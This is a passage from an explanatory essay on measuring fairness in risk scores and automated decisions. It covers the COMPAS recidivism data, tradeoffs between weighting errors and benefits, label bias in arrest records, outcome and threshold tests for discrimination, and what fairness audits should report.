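The calculation above counts the harm done by each missed reoffender as harm to his own group, but his victims may belong to another. Suppose each of the 993 missed reoffenders had one victim. Suppose also that 51 per cent of the victims shared the offender's race, as in the government figures that Hellman cites, and the rest belonged to the other group. About 497 of the victims would then be Black and 496 White.

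Harm to victims is better measured per resident than per defendant, because most victims are not defendants. Broward County has more White than Black residents, so Black people would bear more harm per resident from both false negatives and false positives, and no weighting of the two errors would change which group is harmed more. This would also be true if every victim shared the offender's race, because the score missed more Black reoffenders than White ones.

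These victim counts are rough. The 51 per cent is a national figure for violent crime, while the COMPAS data include many lesser offences, some with no victim. Missing a reoffender also harms a victim only if a higher score would have prevented the crime. Still, the tipping point of 1.7 compares groups of defendants, so an argument about protecting communities needs a different calculation.

Concern for victims can also count against equalising error rates. If a score missed half of all reoffenders in both groups of the four-score example, it would miss 250 people in A and 165 in B. If most victims belonged to the offender's group, members of A would suffer more crime by missed reoffenders than members of B. Whether equalising the rates left members of A better off would depend on how many harmless people in their group it spared.

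### Comparing benefits instead of errors

Loi and colleagues compare the benefits that people with equal claims can expect. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, build this into a general method that asks an assessor to make four choices:

- how much each combination of decision and outcome helps or harms a person
- which groups to compare
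- what, if anything, gives some people a stronger claim than others
- what pattern of benefits would be just

The usual measures of fairness define it as equality between groups. Baumann and colleagues also let an assessor judge a rule by whether it does as much as possible for the worst-off group (maximin), gives that group's benefits extra weight, or brings every group up to some minimum.

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug whose side effects are more common in a minority group. A positive is a patient who would escape the side effects. They suppose that a patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year by going untreated, nothing if the drug works without side effects, and 0.8 if the side effects occur. The hospital therefore treats anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of escaping the side effects, and so treats a smaller share of minority patients. A patient with a 30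 per cent chance can expect to lose 0.56 of a year with treatment and 0.4 without. Treating more minority patients to make the shares equal would harm the additional patients on average, although the unequal shares look unfair if treatment is assumed always to help.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the side effects took away 0.5 of a year instead of 0.8, the same patient would expect to lose 0.35 of a year with treatment, and the hospital would be wrong to refuse her. Someone has to measure or estimate these losses, which Baumann and colleagues admit is difficult in practice. Their method at least requires the assessor to state the estimate, whereas an assessor who compared treatment rates would be assuming, without saying so, that treatment is good for everyone.

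*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly argues that algorithms that enforce a measure of fairness often fail to produce the fair distribution that motivated them, and can even harm the people they were meant to protect. These algorithms include the method of separate cut-offs from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

The choice of pattern can matter as much as the choice of benefits. The criminologist Richard Berk trained an algorithm to forecast rearrest among young offenders, and its false positive rates were 28 per cent for Black offenders and 16 per cent for White offenders. When he made it equalise the groups' error ratios, those rates fell to 22 and 8 per cent. Offenders who were not rearrested became less likely to be flagged in both groups, but the gap between the groups grew from 12 percentage points to 14. The change was therefore worse for someone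 who wants equal false positive rates, but better for someone who wants the lowest possible rate in the worst-off group.

Courts that pursued the second aim to its limit would detain nobody. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) tests rules that limit the highest false positive rate of any group. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate rule had a false positive rate of about 37 per cent in the group where it was highest. Cutting that rate to zero raised the overall error to 44 per cent, roughly the share of defendants who reoffended, because a rule that flags nobody is wrong about every reoffender. A court could choose a limit between these extremes, such as 5 per cent, but it would have to decide how much missed crime to accept in return, and it cannot decide that by considering only the benefits to defendants.

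### Whether one person's gain can answer another's complaint

Suppose the four-score example is about screening for a disease, so that a false alarm and a missed case both harm the patient. Out of every hundred people, A has 18 false alarms and 8 missed cases, while B has 10 and 13. If a missed case is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the average harm is the same in both groups. Yet a healthy member of A is more than twice as likely as a healthy member of B to get a false alarm, and he doesn't benefit when the test catches more of A's sick members.

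In Baumann and colleagues' terms, the disagreement is about whether everyone who takes the test, healthy or sick, has the same claim. If they do, an assessor can pool the whole group and let gains offset losses. If healthy and sick people have separate claims, the assessor must compare the groups twice, once among the healthy and once among the sick, and a gain for the sick cannot make up for a loss to the healthy.

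The case for pooling is fairly strong in screening. Before the test, most people do not know whether they are sick, so each member of A faces both a higher risk of a false alarm and a lower risk of a missed case, and could reasonably accept the exchange. The philosopher John Rawls reasoned similarly about society as a whole when he asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in it.

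This argument is weaker in court, because a defendant often has some idea whether he intends to commit another crime. One who doesn't intend to can expect little benefit from a rule that is lenient toward reoffenders. Huq proposes judging a score by its overall effect on a minority. That is an even weaker answer to the harmless defendant in jail, because many of the people who gain are residents who never come before a judge.

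### Envy and prejudice

Political economists have linked the two main measures to ways a person might compare herself with members of another group. Under certain conditions, error-rate balance amounts to freedom from envy, and predictive parity amounts to freedom from prejudice.

Envy here means preferring the prospects of someone in the other group who will behave as you do. If a COMPAS flag harms a defendant by an amount *h*, the expected harm to a defendant who will not reoffend is 0.45*h* if they are Black and 0.23*h* if they are White. For defendants who will reoffend, it is 0.72*h* if they are Black and 0.52*h* if they are White. Black defendants have reason for envy in both cases, and equal error rates would remove it, provided that a flag is equally harmful in both groups. If jail were twice as damaging for Black defendants, perhaps because they found it harder to get another job,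 they would still be worse off under equal rates.

Prejudice can be understood as what other people conclude about someone from the decision and her group. An employer who knew only these defendants' labels and race would put the chance of reoffending at 63 per cent for a flagged Black defendant and 59 per cent for a flagged White one. For defendants labelled low risk, the figures would be 35 per cent for Black defendants and 29 per cent for White ones. The employer would not think worse of a flagged defendant because of race if predictive values were equal across the two groups, and the same would be true of defendants labelled low risk if false omission rates were equal.

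On this reading, the predictive measures count against Black defendants too. Their higher predictive value is a disadvantage because of what a flag leads others to believe, though it looked like a slight advantage when judged by how often a flag was undeserved. Under Camp's conditions, the group with more reoffenders never has the lower predictive value or false omission rate. It therefore does at least as badly on both measures of prejudice and worse on both measures of envy, so the reversal disappears. The same happens in lending, where lenders refuse a larger share of the good borrowers in a group that repays less often, and think less of those they approve.

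A judge or lender who sees only the score cannot draw these conclusions, so the prejudice arises only when people know a person's group and use it. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't remove both envy and prejudice, for the reasons Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. gave.

Zafar and colleagues use a less demanding notion of envy, as Baumann and colleagues explain. They ask whether a group would prefer the decisions its members would have received by presenting themselves as another group. A score that ignores race always passes this test, so the test has the same weakness as Long's.

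### What the public thinks

If the weight of each error is a moral judgment, researchers could ask the public to make it. Some have begun to do so, but the evidence is limited. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) finds that most earlier surveys covered one country, usually the United States, and at most a few hundred people. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, note that little research compares people's reactions to different types of error.

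*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) compared measures of fairness by how well they explained people's choices about predictions of crime and of skin cancer. The most common match was demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to be predicted positive. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had argued for that measure. When the researchers left it out and repeated the experiment with 50 participants, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates had the most matches, but about half the participants in each setting did not clearly match any measure.

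People may also want different measures for different features of the same decision. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose among eight standard measures or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, defined their own measure 28 times and chose equal opportunity 20 times. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, and equal opportunity requires equal treatment of qualified people. One participant picked four different measures for credit history, loan purpose, foreign-worker status and gender.

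Beliefs about the cause of a gap also seem to matter. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate systems for detecting cancer in two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on Race B was right 78 per cent of the time. Participants rated three combined systems: one 88 per cent accurate for both races, one 83 per cent accurate for both, and one that kept the original accuracies of 88 and 78 per cent.

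Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference between the separate models, but when they saw a difference, they tended to judge a system that kept it as fairer. This is puzzling, because the system with 88 per cent accuracy for both races would have helped Race B without harming Race A. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could build it. They also accepted a gap more readily if they thought one race's cancers were harder to detect, and less readily if they blamed how the data had been collected.

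Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups, so their participants were not typical of patients. They also tested overall accuracy, in which a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally. The study supports the idea that people care why groups differ, but it does not show how to weigh one error against another.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to trade fairness against accuracy in decisions about prison, mortgages, jobs and insurance. In all of these except jobs, participants significantly preferred an option with high bias and no inaccuracy. A system with no inaccuracy makes no errors for anyone, so any bias must lie in something other than error rates, and this preference does not show that participants accepted unequal errors. When the trade was between fairness and data privacy, participants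 in the prison and job cases preferred the option with no bias.

A survey could be more useful for the Broward County calculation if it described the likely crimes and the length of detention, and asked how many missed reoffenders people would accept to spare one harmless defendant from jail. Courts act in the public's name, so the answer would be a reasonable starting point for *w*. But the public could be wrong, and respondents may favor themselves. Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favor, even when told it was biased against certain groups. Most respondents to a general survey will never be defendants, so they can ask for fewer missed reoffenders without expecting to go to jail themselves.

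## What an assessor can conclude when the measures disagree

A difference in base rates can produce both equal predictive values and unequal error rates when a court or lender applies one standard to everybody. An assessor therefore can't safely conclude from equal predictive values that there was one standard, as defenders of calibration tend to, or from unequal error rates that there wasn't, as their critics do. Combining measures sometimes allows a better conclusion, but only if the recorded outcomes are right.

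### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The COMPAS figures count a new arrest as reoffending. Police miss many offences and sometimes arrest people who have committed none, and these label errors can change which group looks worse off.

In the four-score court example, 420 of the 600 people flagged in group A have a record of reoffending. Suppose police arrested 60 of those 420 for offences they did not commit.

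| | Group A, as recorded | Group A, corrected | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 36% | 240 of 560 = 42.9% | 14.9% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 80 of 440 = 18.2% | 39.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 360 of 600 = 60% | 66.7% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 20% | 18.6% |

In the records, a flagged member of B is slightly more likely to be harmless than a flagged member of A. After the correction, a flagged member of A is more likely to be harmless, so this measure no longer favors A. A's disadvantage in false positives also grows. Only the small difference in false omission rates still favors A.

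The damage depends on which records are wrong. If police had made the wrongful arrests at random among A's harmless members, the recorded false positive rate would have been correct, because the people still recorded as harmless would be a fair sample of all the harmless members. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied the opposite error, in which records miss some of a disadvantaged group's positives. Suppose a lender uses the same scores to predict repayment, and its records wrongly list a fifth of B's 330 repayers as defaulters, regardless of their scores. The lender approved 200 of the 330 repayers, and the records show 160 of 264. Both are 60.6 per cent, so the recorded false negative rate is still correct. But the recorded false positive rate rises from 14.9 to 19 per cent, and the recorded predictive value falls from 66.7 to 53.3 per cent.

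Liao and Naghizadeh proved that a lender with such records can still equalise overall approval rates, or approval rates among repayers, as intended. If it equalises false positive rates in the records, the true false positive rates will differ.

Random errors are easier to handle, but the errors in arrest data are unlikely to be random. A high COMPAS score partly reflects past arrests, and someone police watch closely is more likely to have a high score and to be arrested again. Checking a model's accuracy may not reveal that labels are wrong. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a simulation with the COMPAS data in which flipping a fifth of the positive labels in the disadvantaged group barely changed a simple model's balanced accuracy, from 0.67 to 0.68. Flipping four fifths of them lowered it to 0.58.

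### How much error would overturn a finding

Nobody knows who really reoffended in Broward County, but an assessor can work out how many records would have to be wrong to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assumed that the records were right for Black defendants and that some White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

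The gaps in error rates would remain even if Black and White defendants really reoffended equally often. By ProPublica's counts, equal rates would require 296 undetected White reoffenders. By the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues, the actual false positive rate for White defendants would then be between 4 and 29 per cent, depending on those people's scores, still well below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. The actual false negative rate for White defendants would be between 37 and 60 per cent, still above the 28 per cent for Black defendants.

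The reversal could disappear, though. If the 296 White defendants had the same mix of scores as other White defendants without a new arrest, 67 per cent of flagged White defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants. Among defendants rated low risk, the figures would be 43 per cent for White defendants and 35 per cent for Black defendants. Black defendants would then be worse off on all four measures.

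The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is more fragile. On recorded arrests, the score easily passes a standard statistical test (p = 0.49). But 20 undetected White reoffenders would be enough to make it fail if they all scored 8, as would 30 with scores between 6 and 8. These are worst cases, and a score can fail a significance test without being badly miscalibrated. Label error can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overstate White offenders' risk, but it could be calibrated if about 7 per cent of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

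All this assumes that the missing offenders are White. For drug offences the assumption is plausible, because surveys suggest that White Americans use and sell drugs at least as much as Black Americans, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. For violent offences the evidence is against it. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested 56 per cent of the White offenders and 42 per cent of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for robbery (36 against 19 per cent) and small for murder (73 against 67 per cent).

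Much of this difference came from where the offences happened. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent in Nashville. Within each city, the arrest rates for the two races were similar. If Black offenders are also less likely to be arrested for violent reoffending in Florida, which was not among the 16 states, the records miss more Black reoffenders than White ones, and the true predictive gaps are wider than the recorded ones. The COMPAS records combine drug offences, violence and many other offences, so it isn't clear in which direction they are biased.

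### Whether race raises the score

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to measure bias in COMPAS without relying on error rates. They used 60,789 scores from ProPublica's records to compare Black people with similar people of other races. They made the comparison in three ways: weighting the records so that the two groups resembled each other, matching individuals, and using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that sorts people into many small sets with similar characteristics and compares scores within each set. Black people's scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method.

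The article describes this as the causal effect of race, but the estimate depends on which characteristics were held constant. These include age, sex, marital status and custody status, but not the number of prior offences, although the article says that the comparison controls for criminal history. Black defendants in these data are more likely to have prior arrests, which could account for some or all of the difference. Those arrests may reflect unequal policing, but that is a different claim from saying that race raises the scores of people with the same record.

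Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that common AI models make the bias worse. In the original data, other people were 0.48 times as likely as Black people to have a high-risk score. When they trained a simple model on those data, the ratio in its predictions was 0.38. This is weak evidence of added bias, because turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions often widens a gap between groups. In the four-score example, members of B reoffend 0.66 times as often as members of A, but the court flags them 0.5 times as often, even though the score is exactly right about both groups.

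Their estimate of the race effect is close to another study's estimate of the racial gap in pretrial detention, about 11 per cent. They take this as a strong sign that biased arrests explain their result but accept that it is "not conclusive proof". They could not check this explanation because they had no data on actual offending.

### Success rates as a test of discrimination

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at how decisions turn out for the people selected. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black applicants who get loans should repay more often than White borrowers. If police officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, those searches should find contraband less often than searches of White drivers. The test compares positive predictive values, as Northpointe did. The older benchmark test compares how often each group gets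 a loan or undergoes a search.

Infra-marginality can mislead both tests. Simoiu and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem, using data on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
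| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Black and Hispanic drivers, both tests suggest discrimination. For Asian drivers the tests conflict, because officers searched them less often than White drivers but also found less when they did. The tests also disagreed in 42 of 100 departments when comparing Black and White drivers. Both tests suggested discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against White drivers in one.

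The last column of the table comes from Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test. It assumes that an officer estimates each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if the chance exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race. One department's search and success rates are not enough to determine its thresholds, since many combinations of thresholds and risk distributions would produce the same rates. The researchers therefore assumed that each race's risk distribution varies between departments in a regular way, and looked for the thresholds that best fitted all 100 departments at once.

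In Raleigh, officers searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of White drivers. They found contraband in 16 per cent of the searches of Black drivers and 13 per cent of the searches of White drivers. The outcome test indicates that officers discriminated against White drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite, with search thresholds of 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for White drivers. A likely reason for the disagreement is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of White drivers. Such searches succeed about half the time across the state, so they could raise the overall success rate for Black drivers even if officers also searched many of them on weak suspicion.

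This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the thresholds depend on the shape the researchers assumed for the risk distributions, which nobody can observe directly.

### When the two simple tests agree

Gaebler and Goel (2024) avoided most of those assumptions in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. They proved that when the benchmark and outcome tests both indicate that one group is held to a stricter standard, it is, provided the groups' risk distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio.

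Suppose a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men, but women who get loans repay more often. The proof shows by contradiction that the lender's threshold for women must be higher than its threshold for men.

Suppose the lender holds women to the same threshold as men or a lower one. If women have the higher base rate of repayment, the monotone condition implies that at least as large a share of women as of men lies above any given threshold. The lender would then approve at least as large a share of women, which contradicts women's lower approval rate. If men have the higher base rate, men above any given threshold repay at least as often as women above it, and lowering the threshold for women would only reduce the average repayment rate of approved women. Approved women would then repay no more often than approved men, which contradicts their higher repayment rate. So the lender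 must hold women to a higher threshold than men.

The monotone condition is essential because without it both tests can give the same wrong result, as they did for the blue and red drivers in the invented example from Simoiu and colleagues. As Camp noted, Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly holds in several real settings. They also simulated many pairs of thresholds with the same data. The combined test was often inconclusive, but when it did indicate discrimination, it was nearly always right.

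They also applied it to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 Californian police agencies. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than White people and found contraband less often, which indicates that they searched Black people on less suspicion. The same was true of Hispanic people in 32 agencies. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. In about a third of the agencies, the outcome test alone would have suggested discrimination against White people relative to Black people.

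These results concern only the decision to search someone police have already stopped. If police stopped more low-risk Black people, the search rate for Black people would fall, much as extra arrests lowered group A's false positive rate. That could make the test inconclusive.

In the four-score example, a harsher standard for A would tend to produce a higher detention rate and a lower predictive value. The court detains 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, but A's predictive value is also higher, at 70 per cent against 66.7. The test is therefore inconclusive, and correctly does not find a double standard. It is also inconclusive in Broward County, where both the flagged share and the predictive value were higher for Black defendants.

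The court may still be applying a double standard when the result is inconclusive. Suppose it also detained 50 members of A who score 30, while releasing everyone in B with that score. A's predictive value would still be 66.9 per cent, just above B's, so the test would miss the double standard.

Label error can also hide a harsher standard. In the corrected version of the example, A's predictive value is only 60 per cent, so the test would indicate a harsher standard for A. This seems right, because the members of A whom the court flags pose less real risk than their scores imply, even though the court uses one cut-off for everybody. In Broward County, 33 undetected reoffenders among the 854 flagged White defendants would be enough to change the result in the same way.

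### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

Many audits compare selection rates without examining what standard produced them. They usually use the four-fifths rule, which US regulators adopted for hiring in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of that of the group with the highest rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

COMPAS fails this test. By ProPublica's counts, it rated 41 per cent of Black defendants and 65 per cent of White defendants low risk, a ratio of 0.63. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a similar ratio, 0.645, for a standard classifier on the COMPAS data. Yet COMPAS passed the calibration test that Fogliato and colleagues ran on recorded arrests. If an auditor publishes only one of these results, the choice of measure determines whether COMPAS passes or fails.

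A low ratio doesn't prove a double standard. In the four-score example, the court releases 40 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.57, although it treats everyone with the same score alike. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain that a practice with unequal effects on protected groups can be lawful if it serves a valid business need. They also cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that developers should have a duty to search for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. An auditor would then have to check whether the gap was avoidable, which can't be determined from the ratio alone.

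The rule's result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a score flags 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, the ratio of the unflagged shares (90 and 95 per cent) is 0.95, which passes easily, but the ratio of the flagged shares is 0.5, which fails badly. Researchers apply the rule outside employment by convention. Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the US law on credit discrimination does not adopt it.

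Narla's evaluations report gaps in selection rates and error rates, along with the selection ratio and the loss of accuracy where available. This set of measures is broader than in many audits, but it includes no predictive values. An auditor using it could therefore find that a group was worse off on error rates without learning that it was better off on predictive measures.

How an auditor assigns people to groups can matter as much as the fairness measure. When lenders have no record of race, auditors often infer it from names or addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that using inferred race in a regression can hide real disparities or produce false ones, depending on who is misclassified. VantageScore's reliance on ZIP codes had a similar effect.

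### Whether imposed parity helps the intended group

An auditor who finds a gap may recommend changing the model to close it. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) asked when this helps the group with the lower rate. They treated selection as a benefit and considered rules that make the fewest harmful mistakes while limiting the gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. They proved that when the rule can use group membership, it never makes the disadvantaged group worse off or the advantaged group better off. Without that information, either group can gain or lose, and both can lose at once.

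An invented example shows how. A lender cannot use applicants' group, and it approves anyone more likely than not to repay.

| Applicant's record | Chance of repaying | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 30 | 30 |
| Middling | 51% | 40 | 10 |
| Weak | 10% | 30 | 60 |

The lender approves 70 of the 100 advantaged applicants and 40 of the 100 disadvantaged ones. If it must approve equal shares of both groups without using group membership, its cheapest option is to refuse everyone with a middling record, since lending to people with weak records would bring many defaults. Approvals then fall to 30 in each group, and ten disadvantaged applicants lose loans because of a rule meant to help their group. If the lender could use group membership, it could instead refuse only 30 of the advantaged applicants with middling records, leaving 40 approvals in each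 group.

US law restricts this use of group membership in lending and hiring, so the guarantee is missing in two of the fields where people most often demand parity.

Even when a model may use group membership, results on real data don't always match the theorem. Narla tested a popular tool that sets a separate threshold for each group, in eight evaluations covering fields such as criminal justice, lending and health care. When selection rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the tool reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it increased disparity in 3 of 4. All five failures in the large-gap cases reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data, so they may have come from noise. The four small-gap cases are too few to prove much, and a gap already close to zero has more room to grow than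 to shrink.

A smaller gap also doesn't show who gained. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model that predicts reoffending until it flagged nearly equal shares of Black people and others, then checked its predictions against later arrests.

| | Black people, before | Black people, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Flagged | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
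| Flagged, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model reached near-parity by flagging almost nobody. Harmless people in both groups benefited, but the model missed 421 of the 441 people whom police later arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this need not make society worse off, because rearrest is a biased measure of crime and courts should care mainly about violence. They are right that a missed arrest is not always a missed crime. But their argument holds only if hardly any of the additional missed arrests reflect a crime worth preventing, and they have no data to show this. They concede that such an adjustment could correct too much or too little.

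A version adjusted towards equalized odds was less extreme. It cut the false positive rate from 27 to 8 per cent for Black people and from 10 to 3 per cent for others. The false negative rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent for Black people and from 50 to 72 per cent for others. The gap between the groups narrowed for both rates, but the model again flagged far fewer people in each group.

In an earlier study of US mortgage applications, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise, an adjusted model increased approvals of Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. The false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. The recorded outcome was whether a lender had approved the application, so a false positive was someone the model approved but a lender had turned down. The rate therefore measures disagreement with past lenders, not how many of the new borrowers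 would default.

### What an audit should report

An audit should give the four counts for each group (true and false positives, true and false negatives) at the threshold in use. Readers can then calculate every rate and ratio, including any the auditor would rather leave out. Northpointe's critics and defenders could argue from the same figures because ProPublica published its data.

The counts don't show how people are spread across the scores, so an audit also needs the number of people and positives at each score, by group. A reader can use these figures to check calibration, see whether the likelihood ratio is monotone and try other thresholds. The auditor should also give margins of error, since when a group is small, a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

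Some of the most important facts are about where the data came from:

- what event the records count as the outcome, and what they probably miss
- how many wrong records, and in which group, would reverse each main finding
- how the auditor determined people's group membership
- how people came to be assessed, and whether that has changed

The audit should also report what happens to people who are flagged, because the same error rates can mean wrongful detention in one setting and unneeded help in another.

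If the auditor recommends an adjustment, the report should state each group's counts before and after it, the change in the gap, and whether the adjusted rule uses group membership. Someone has to repeat the audit whenever the model or the people it assesses change. Narla describes a credit model that passes its audit at launch. After it is retrained six months later, its accuracy holds steady but the gap between groups widens.
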